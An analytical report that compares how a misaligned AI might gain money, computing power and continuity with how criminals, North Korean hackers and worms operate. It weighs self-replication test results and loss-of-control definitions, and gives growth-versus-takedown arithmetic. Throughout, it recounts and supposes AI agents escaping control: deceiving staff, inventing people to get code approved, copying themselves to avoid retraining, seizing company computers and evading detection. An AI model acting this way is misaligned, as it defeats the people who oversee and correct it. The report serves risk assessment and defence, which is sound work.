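Anthropic and the UK institute planned more outside scrutiny of the other incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic promised an in-depth analysis of both its own cases and the one in the UK. In September, the company announced an agreement letting METR examine its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to staff who could share confidential information. The UK institute also intended to have METR review its case, in which Mythos 5 invented people to get its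 code approved.

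## How far an AI's methods would resemble those of criminals and spies

An AI that wanted money, computers or access against its developers' wishes could use the methods of criminals and spies, who have spent decades learning to turn unauthorised access into cash and information. The agents in the 2026 incidents did some of the same things, such as collecting credentials and inventing false identities.

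If a misaligned AI would mostly do what human intruders do, existing security already offers some protection against it, and the record of human crime gives a rough idea of how much the AI could gain. The comparison is weaker where an AI has different needs than a person or faces different risks.

### What online crime pays

In 2025, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. They filed 1,008,597 complaints, with an average loss of about $21,000. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion. The largest category IC3 lists is investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, at $3 billion, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The two kinds of data breach IC3 lists cost victims about $1.7 billion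 in total.

Criminals made most of their money by deceiving people, and much less by stealing data. An AI that copied the most profitable human crimes would spend more time lying than hacking, and would need to be persuasive as well as good with computers.

Extortion pays less. Criminals who use ransomware lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, until the victim pays. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, counted 4,194 ransomware incidents between 2022 and 2024, with payments of more than $2.1 billion, or about $500,000 per incident. For 2025, the research company Chainalysis has traced about $820 million in payments worldwide, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Its initial count for 2024 was $813 million, but criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, so income per claimed attack fell by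 about a third. Only 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share on record.

An AI that took up extortion would compete with many existing criminals, and victims increasingly refuse to pay. It might still have more reason than most people to turn to crime, because it can't easily open a bank account or go to court to defend what it earns.

### An isolated state that steals

North Korea is the nearest human equivalent to an actor in that position. The Record describes its cryptocurrency thefts and remote workers as a way to make up for being cut off from the global financial system.

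North Korean hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, including $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. In late October 2026 they took $6.36 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. That theft equals 22% of North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product, according to Lee's *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026).

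TRM Labs attributes 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, but Chainalysis, which also traces cryptocurrency, gives a similar figure of nearly 89%.

Five of the 100 thefts brought in $9.1 billion, 71% of the total, while the other 95 averaged about $39 million each. Anyone who judged the hackers by a typical year would have badly underestimated how much they could steal in one night.

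North Korea also earns money by placing workers in foreign companies under false identities. In October 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced action against schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies. Investigators seized about 187 devices and searched more than 40 sites in Texas where they suspected helpers kept computers for the workers. The North Korean government takes most of the workers' wages, which bring it hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026). Some workers have also stolen data or extorted money from their employers.

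A misaligned AI may resemble these workers more than it resembles the hackers. The workers do useful work for an employer, and the job gives them access that they can use for someone else's purposes. An AI agent that a company has chosen to install is already in this position and doesn't need a false identity.

But North Korea has advantages that no AI has. It is a state with an army, nuclear weapons and borders that foreign police can't cross. It also has a powerful ally in Russia. Lee cites an estimate that supporting Russia's war in Ukraine has brought North Korea $22 billion since 2022, which is more than it has stolen in cryptocurrency since 2017. An AI would have to run on computers in other people's buildings, where the owners could unplug them. North Korea shows that an isolated actor can steal billions of dollars over many years, but it is much less clear whether an actor without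 a country could do so.

### AI agents that people direct

Criminals and governments have already used AI for much of the work of breaking into computer systems. In 2024 a group called FunkSec, whose members apparently had little technical skill, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang. AI had generated much of the group's code, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, but people still used the tools themselves.

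In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude carried out much of the intrusion and helped decide which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but we can't tell from them how much the criminal earned, since many victims of extortion never pay. Anthropic also reported that North Korean remote workers had used Claude to get and keep their jobs.

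In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude agents to do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, and it broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that didn't work.

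The evidence about North Korea's use of AI in 2026 is less direct. Lee quotes an April statement by TRM Labs that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers were using AI tools. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that researchers told Bloomberg in November that AI might be helping the hackers choose which companies to rob. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the thieves who robbed Binance moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. But ordinary software can automate payments, so this isn't evidence that an AI agent was involved. None of these reports shows how much an AI did alone.

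Official statistics are only beginning to include AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The true share may be higher, because many victims cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them.

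In the extortion and espionage cases, people directed the AI to get money or secrets for them. The cases are good evidence that AI agents can do most of what human intruders do, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would choose to do if nobody had given it a target.

#### Why cheap attempts matter

The need for skilled labour has always limited cybercrime. A criminal can study one rich company for months or send the same crude message to a million people, but can't study each of those million people. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents remove this limit, because they can make many tailored attempts cheaply and need only a few to succeed.

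Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $10,000. Each attack then brings in $10 on average, so a criminal who spends $50 of labour on each one will lose money. If an AI agent can do the same work for $1, the criminal makes an average of $9 per attack and has a reason to launch as many as possible. Small businesses and ordinary households that were never worth a skilled criminal's time become worth attacking.

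A misaligned AI could use the same economics, but it would have more to lose from attracting attention. Even if each attempt had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading investigators to the AI, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts did. An AI whose developers could switch it off might be less willing to accept that risk than a criminal in a country that doesn't extradite its citizens.

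This suggests that a careful misaligned AI would behave more like a spy than like a fraudster. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the break-in to get paid, and nearly three-quarters of ransomware victims then refuse to pay, whereas a spy hopes never to be discovered. The AI in Shlegeris's data centre resembles a spy in this respect, because it hides its control from the staff for a month.

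### Where an AI would differ

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe a misaligned AI as security analysts would describe a gang or a foreign intelligence service, by its identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. They call the profile exploratory, since no such AI had been confirmed when they published it in June 2026. The method suits the problem because analysts can apply it without knowing what the AI is thinking. It also shows several ways in which an AI would differ from a human intruder:

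| | Criminal gang | North Korea's hackers | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it mainly needs | Cash to spend | Foreign currency for the state | Computing power to run on |
| How it grows | Recruits people it can trust | Trains students for three to five years | Copies itself if it can find enough computers |
| What it risks if caught | Prison | Sanctions and criminal charges | Shutdown or retraining, perhaps of every copy |
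| Where it usually starts | Outside the victim's systems | Outside, or in a job under a false identity | Often inside its developer's systems |

#### Computing power instead of cash

Cryptocurrency thieves have to turn what they steal into money they can spend. North Korea's stolen funds can pass through organised crime networks, human intermediaries and cash, according to RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026). In October 2026, the US Treasury accused two Russians of converting about $3.5 million each for a North Korean company, as Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*.

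An AI that took over other people's computers could avoid this stage, because it could use the computing power immediately. That would leave investigators fewer payments to follow and fewer accomplices to question.

Stolen computing time, however, can't be saved for later, whereas stolen cryptocurrency can sit untouched for years. A large AI needs powerful machines for as long as it is running, so it has to go on stealing or start paying. The machines' owners pay for the electricity and may notice that their own work has slowed down. A criminal who needs to avoid attention can stop for six months, but an AI that gave up all its computers couldn't act again unless something or someone restarted it from a stored copy.

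#### Numbers and speed

An AI with enough computers can run more copies of itself, each with all its skills. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, needed no separate training. More computing power also makes an AI more capable, so each gain can help it make the next, which is usually not true of the cash a gang steals.

Bollinger and colleagues expect that an AI could acquire resources within hours, whereas human campaigns take weeks or months. The Binance theft shows that the last stage of a human operation can already be very fast, so an AI would save time mainly in the preparation, when human intruders study their target and work out what to do next. Network defenders often rely on detecting intruders during that stage, before they steal anything valuable.

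#### Patience and punishment

A security specialist quoted by Lee says state hackers have "years of patience". These hackers can expect their employer to want the same things in five years. A present-day AI may be less patient than a human spy, because its developers could soon replace it with a model that has different goals.

An AI has no reason to fear prison, and losing one copy may not matter much to it while others are running. But copies of one model share the same habits, so investigators who learn to recognise one can look for the rest, as they could with a gang whose members all behaved identically. An AI therefore risks less than a criminal does when one copy is caught, unless its developers understand what they have found, in which case it risks much more.

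#### Human helpers

A human criminal needs other people for many things that an AI could do alone, such as translating messages or writing code. An AI would still need people for anything physical, such as moving equipment, signing for a delivery or repairing a server. Each helper could talk to the police or demand more money.

People who help an AI need not know that they are working for one. The companies that hired North Korean workers didn't know whom they had hired, and some of them paid wages for good work. Someone who received instructions and payment online from an AI might similarly assume that the employer was an ordinary business.

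#### Starting inside

An AI agent working in a developer's own research systems already has permission to use them, while most criminals start outside the system they want to steal from. The agent's closest human counterpart is therefore a dishonest employee.

Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company that realises it may be modified after a coming evaluation. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and copies itself onto outside computers. By the time researchers notice the unusual use of resources and try to isolate it, the copies are already running. The agent pays for more computers partly through lawful work, reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for finding them.

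In this example, the agent's most valuable theft is from its developer, and it happens before the agent does anything a bank or the police would notice. We can learn very little from cybercrime figures about how often such a theft would succeed.

### What ordinary security would catch

Many safeguards work against an AI as they do against a human intruder. A company that confirms large payments in person can stop a false invoice whether a criminal or an AI wrote it. After the Binance theft, according to TRM Labs, organisations that could freeze some of the stolen cryptocurrency did so, regaining control of nearly $2.7 billion, about 42% of the total. They could have done the same if the thief had been an AI. But the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze, and an AI that got that far would also have kept that money.

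The safeguards are weakest against an AI that uses access it already has. If an agent's job includes requesting computers, one more request is not obviously an intrusion. To notice a problem, staff would have to check whether the work justified the request, as an auditor checks an employee's expenses. They would also have to be willing to question an agent that was otherwise doing well.

A misaligned AI that behaved like a clumsy criminal would probably run into the same obstacles that stop clumsy criminals. This is somewhat reassuring about the first AIs to try, but it would give more careful AIs an advantage.

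### Is anyone behind the AI?

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within about two days, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. It linked the theft to TraderTraitor, a group it had already held responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Investigators can often identify human hackers this way because the hackers have used certain accounts, worked with certain people and moved money in certain ways before.

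A newly escaped AI would have no criminal record, no friends to question, and no country or political cause. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it would at first be traceable to the company that trained it and the task it was doing. It would become harder to trace as it moved to computers of its own.

Even when an investigator knows that an AI carried out an intrusion, the evidence on the victim's computers may not show whether anyone told it to. An agent could steal the same files whether it was following a spy's orders or acting for its own purposes. OpenAI could establish what had happened at Hugging Face because it had records of its agents' work and reasoning. If the agents had been running on stolen computers, there might have been no such records.

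Investigators will also expect to find a person behind an intrusion, and at present they would usually be right. Suppose that one AI intrusion in 10,000 happens without a person directing it, and that investigators have a test that is right 99% of the time. If they used it on 10,000 intrusions, it would probably flag the one undirected case, along with about 100 that a person directed. Each flagged case would have only about a 1% chance of being an AI acting alone, so the test would be of little use until such cases became more common.

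Even if investigators find a suspect, they might not be able to tell whether a person or an AI was responsible for the crime. The person who rented the server or received the money could be the AI's employer, its customer or its unwitting helper. If investigators find no suspect, a person could still be responsible, because competent criminals are hard to find.

In some cases, both descriptions will be partly true. In 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a destructive program called NotPetya, which spread to more than 100 countries and caused at least $10 billion in damage. The Global Initiative notes that some people regard the spread as a risk the attackers accepted, while others think they lost control. An AI agent could similarly exceed its orders by continuing to attack after its operator wanted it to stop or by choosing its own targets, as the agents in the 2026 incidents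 did.

Mistaking an AI's crimes for a human's, or the reverse, could do harm. A government that mistook an AI's theft for the work of a foreign state might retaliate against an innocent country. A criminal who had told an AI agent to rob a bank might claim that it had acted on its own, and prosecutors might struggle to disprove this.

Whether a person is directing the AI also affects what investigators should do next. If someone is, arresting them may end the attacks. If nobody is, investigators have to find the computers the AI is running on and check whether it has left copies elsewhere. If the police arrested someone instead, they might close the case while the AI was still running.

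## Whether small gains could grow into a catastrophe

An AI that escaped its developers and kept running on stolen computers might never do much harm. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to turn a few machines and some money into so much power that people couldn't take back control. It could do that only if it gained resources faster than people took them away.

### Where harm becomes loss of control

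The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition is meant for severe scenarios, and the report treats the misbehaviour of today's agents as a separate problem. For loss of control to happen, AIs would have to be able to undermine human control and inclined to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity.

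*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rates events on a graded scale by their severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm).

| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, too little to count as a national-level event by the US government's economic threshold | Fairly easily |
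| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible, such as human extinction | No |

On this scale, the attack on Hugging Face probably counts as a deviation, because the company locked the agents out within days. If AIs shut down a country's banks and engineers needed a month to remove the AIs, that would count as bounded loss of control.

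The two definitions differ mainly over cases like the banks. According to Stix and colleagues, the definition in the 2025 edition of the international report implied that people would have no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 definition also covers cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, so it would include the worst events that Stix and colleagues call bounded.

Their scale has no obvious place for a world in which people survive but AIs are permanently in charge, which is where several of the gradual scenarios lead. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because they consider it too uncertain. Bengio and colleagues include it by mentioning the marginalisation of humanity as well as its extinction.

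*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower threshold, saying that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026. People who disagree about whether loss of control has already happened may therefore agree about all the facts.

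### What an escaped AI would need

To grow outside its developer's computers, an AI would need four things:

- A model that can run elsewhere. A computer can run a model only if it has the model's weights, the very large files of numbers that training produces. An agent that escapes without them still depends on its developer's machines and stops when the developer cuts it off.
- Computing power, from machines with suitable chips and enough memory.
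- Income, or a continuing supply of stolen machines, because computers cost money to run.
- Continuity after discovery, so that the AI survives when people find some of its copies.

An AI that couldn't get its own weights might install a freely available model on another computer and give it instructions. The substitute would probably be less capable, and it might not share the first AI's goals, in which case it would pursue them only as far as it followed the instructions.

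### What tests have measured

AISI's 2025 set of tests, *RepliBench*, covered similar requirements. The institute gave seven leading models 20 kinds of task. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. This standard was lenient, since a model that succeeded in only 7% of its attempts would have met it.

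The models were good at renting computers, but all of them failed a simulated version of the identity checks banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past realistic protections around a model's weights. AISI expected them to become much better at the identity check soon.

The tests covered each step separately, so a model that can do each one might still fail to put them together. A model that can't do all the steps probably can't spread by itself. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI again found that models were better at getting money and computing power than at running on new machines and keeping access to them. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI judged in the report that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real-world conditions.

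Air, Volkov and colleagues combined several of the steps in one test, published in May 2026 as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and start a working copy of an AI on it.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
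| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These figures leave out runs where the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures. None of these models had access to its own weights, so each installed a copy of Qwen, a model that anyone can download.

Success at a long task can rise suddenly even if a model improves steadily at each part of it. If a task has four steps, a model that succeeds at each step half the time will finish about 6% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish about 81%. A low score on a test of such tasks is therefore weak evidence that the next model will also score low.

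In another experiment, a small Qwen model copied itself and its instructions from one machine to the next until it had reached three new ones. The four machines were on three continents, and the process took less than three hours without human help. But every target had one easily exploited weakness and no real defences, and the researchers had provided suitable chips and told the agent where to find each machine. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in the real world. The experiment shows that current models can copy an AI without much difficulty, but it doesn't show that they could keep finding places to put the copies.

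Other tests suggest that models get better at copying themselves as their general ability improves. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades models by levels of replication and persistence, cites earlier evidence that more capable models complete more of the steps involved. If so, developers could create a model that is good at copying itself without training it to do so.

Uuk and colleagues were more cautious in October 2026, rating the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflicted. They counted RepliBench as evidence against the ability because models fell short on some of the necessary steps. In the other study, Air and colleagues reported that a model with direct access to its target copied itself in 70% of attempts. Both studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating doesn't reflect the jump from 6% to 81%.

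Uuk and colleagues also point out that stronger evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, because the most realistic test would be to release an AI on the internet and see whether anyone could stop it.

#### Longer tasks

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AIs could not yet operate independently for long enough for loss of control to occur. Agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of what they had done. That obstacle has since become smaller. In May, AISI reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, that the doubling was getting faster, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

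A cybersecurity task has a clear end, whereas an escaped AI would have to keep paying for computers, replacing lost copies and avoiding investigators for months. Bengio and colleagues stress that such an AI would need to combine many abilities over a long period.

AIs would also have to attempt self-replication, and Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although success on its simplified replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Meanwhile, Anthropic's safety rules no longer list self-replication among the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's no longer make a model's release depend on it.

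### What companies and their reviewers concluded

An AI could also start small without leaving its developer's systems. METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 concluded that agents at four AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments by secretly running copies, but probably couldn't keep them running against a serious effort to remove them.

The events at OpenAI that July fit this judgement fairly well. Agents organised themselves without permission and took over some of the company's computers, but lost control of them once staff understood what was happening. The agents had hardly tried to hide from people, however, so we don't know how long a more secretive group would have lasted.

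METR's conclusion gives some reassurance about the models of early 2026, but those models may already be out of date. The sources also disagree about which requirement is hardest to meet:

| Source | Models or period covered | Hardest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Early 2025 | Passing identity checks, getting protected weights and keeping copies running |
| AISI's later results | Third quarter of 2025 | Running on new machines and keeping access to them |
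| Bengio and colleagues | Up to early 2026 | Combining many abilities over a long period |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | February and March 2026 | Making an unauthorised deployment robust |
| Air and colleagues | Up to March 2026 | Finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips |

Most of these answers involve some form of continuity. Identity checks matter mainly to an AI that tries to pay for its computers, since one that steals them doesn't need a bank account.

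Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere would very likely have been noticed. If a model did have such misalignment, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

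Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the company's report, so they could look for gaps in the argument but couldn't verify the facts behind it. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process.

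Even with full access, reviewers would have trouble checking a rating of "low". Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AIs might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

### Copying, speed and reinvestment

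The best argument that growth could be rapid is that an AI can copy itself much faster than people usually respond. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite 10 days as the typical time a company takes to detect an intrusion. Some incidents take far longer to discover, such as Anthropic's January incident, which went unnoticed until August.

If every copy of an AI made another copy each hour, a single AI would become about 8.6 billion in 33 hours, more than one for each person on Earth. Nothing like that could happen, because there aren't enough suitable computers. The supply of computers would limit the AI's growth long before time did.

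Copies of an AI multiply only if an attempt to make a new copy is more likely to succeed than to get the old one removed. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of producing a new copy and a 5% chance of leading defenders to the copy that made it. On average, 100 copies will then produce 120 new ones before defenders remove them, and the population will grow. If the chance of discovery is 10%, they will produce only 60, and the population will die out. Growth therefore depends on the discovery rate as well as the success rate, and even a low success rate can be enough if failed attempts go unnoticed.

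An AI that pays for its computers faces a similar threshold. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a chip that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a copy costs $36 a day. If each copy earns $40 a day and spends it all on computing, the number of copies doubles in about a week. If each earns $35, the number halves in less than four weeks. The agent that earned 63 cents a day was far below the threshold, but a modest improvement could take a much better agent from slow decline to rapid growth.

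Reinvestment eventually becomes harder. Ten copies doing freelance translation may all find work, but ten million would drive down the price. One large theft could pay for an early expansion. The average take from North Korea's smaller cryptocurrency thefts, roughly $39 million, would rent about 3,000 of these chips for a year. That would be a serious problem, but running the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation would cost nearly $4 trillion a year at the same price.

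Those 3,000 copies would also be of a small model. Larger models need more expensive machines, and Air and colleagues write that the most capable may need specialised infrastructure. They expect this obstacle to shrink as small models improve and more organisations install suitable chips. But defenders will have better models too, so an escaped AI wouldn't necessarily gain on them.

### Discovery, takedown and competition

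Growth makes an AI easier to find, because more copies use more electricity, move more data and leave more victims who might complain. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual chip use among the signs defenders could look for, although they note that ordinary AI companies produce the same signs every day. Copies also varied in how they set themselves up, so defenders couldn't rely on finding identical installations.

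The effect of a single takedown depends on how many of the AI's copies it misses. Suppose the copies double every week and defenders remove 90% of them. If the rest keep multiplying at the same rate, the population will recover in a little over three weeks. If defenders remove 99%, it will recover in less than seven. To stop the growth, defenders have to find every copy, keep removing copies faster than the AI makes new ones, or repair the weaknesses it depends on. Repairs have a lasting effect because they also protect machines that the AI hasn't reached.

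Defenders can use AI for much of this work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when Anthropic broadened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts, an initial scan selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Such help has limits, since the monitor that Anthropic tested accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning. But defenders can lawfully buy as much computing power as they can afford, while an escaped AI has to hide whatever it uses.

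An escaped AI would also compete with criminals, who want many of the same machines. Air and colleagues expect both criminals and state-backed groups to have reasons to release self-copying agents. If they did so first, owners would have a strong incentive to secure vulnerable machines before a misaligned AI reached them. But investigators already dealing with dozens of such outbreaks might not notice that no human controlled one of them.

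### What worms and botnets did

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and botnets are networks of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. Both have spread widely without being intelligent, so they are a useful check on these arguments.

Computer worms have long been able to spread quickly and further than intended. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. In 1988, a graduate student released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and did far more damage than the student had planned.

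Some of these programs have also been very hard to remove. Conficker infected millions of computers starting in late 2008, and many stayed infected for years despite an international effort to clean them up. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the network behind Emotet, one of the largest botnets, but it was active again by November.

But attackers who infected large numbers of computers have gained little power from them. Conficker's operators hardly used the network of computers it infected. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals, but a researcher stopped the main outbreak the same day, and victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom. Both outbreaks did serious harm, but neither came close to giving the attackers control of a country.

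Most machines in past botnets would also have been of little use for running a large AI. Mirai, which disrupted major websites in 2016, ran mostly on devices such as home routers and security cameras. An AI could use such devices to attack other systems, but it couldn't run on them. Even ordinary home computers would be a poor substitute for a data centre, as Steinhardt's advisers warned.

An important weakness of the comparison is that an ordinary worm keeps using the same few methods until its creator changes them, so one repair can stop it everywhere. An AI could notice that a method had stopped working and try another, and it could decide what to do with each machine it took over. Past worms are therefore good evidence that self-copying programs can outlast attempts to remove them, but weaker evidence that an AI with a million machines would achieve as little as Conficker's operators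 did.

### How little growth might be enough

An AI needs to gain less power to cause a catastrophe if people have already given it access to important systems. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AIs have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something went wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that society is very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, although they don't estimate the probability of any particular scenario.

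An AI that helps run a power grid, for example, could cause a national emergency without stealing any computers. But it couldn't keep control for long if engineers could disconnect it and run the grid by hand. If nobody remembered how to do that, the emergency would be much harder to contain, even though the AI had gained nothing.

The same reasoning applies inside an AI company, which already supplies the hardware and pays the bills. The AI's weights are already on the company's machines, so it has to gain control of them rather than smuggle them out. Continuity is the main one of the four requirements left, so Shlegeris's AI starts by deceiving the staff who could shut it down. In its report, Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use.

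The obstacles to spreading across the internet are only partly reassuring about a gradual takeover, because a shortage of vulnerable machines with suitable chips would hold back an escaped AI but not one that had secretly taken over its developer's data centre. To make that harder, companies could follow the advice of Stix and colleagues and give each AI only the permissions it needs for its task, after considering what else it could do with them.
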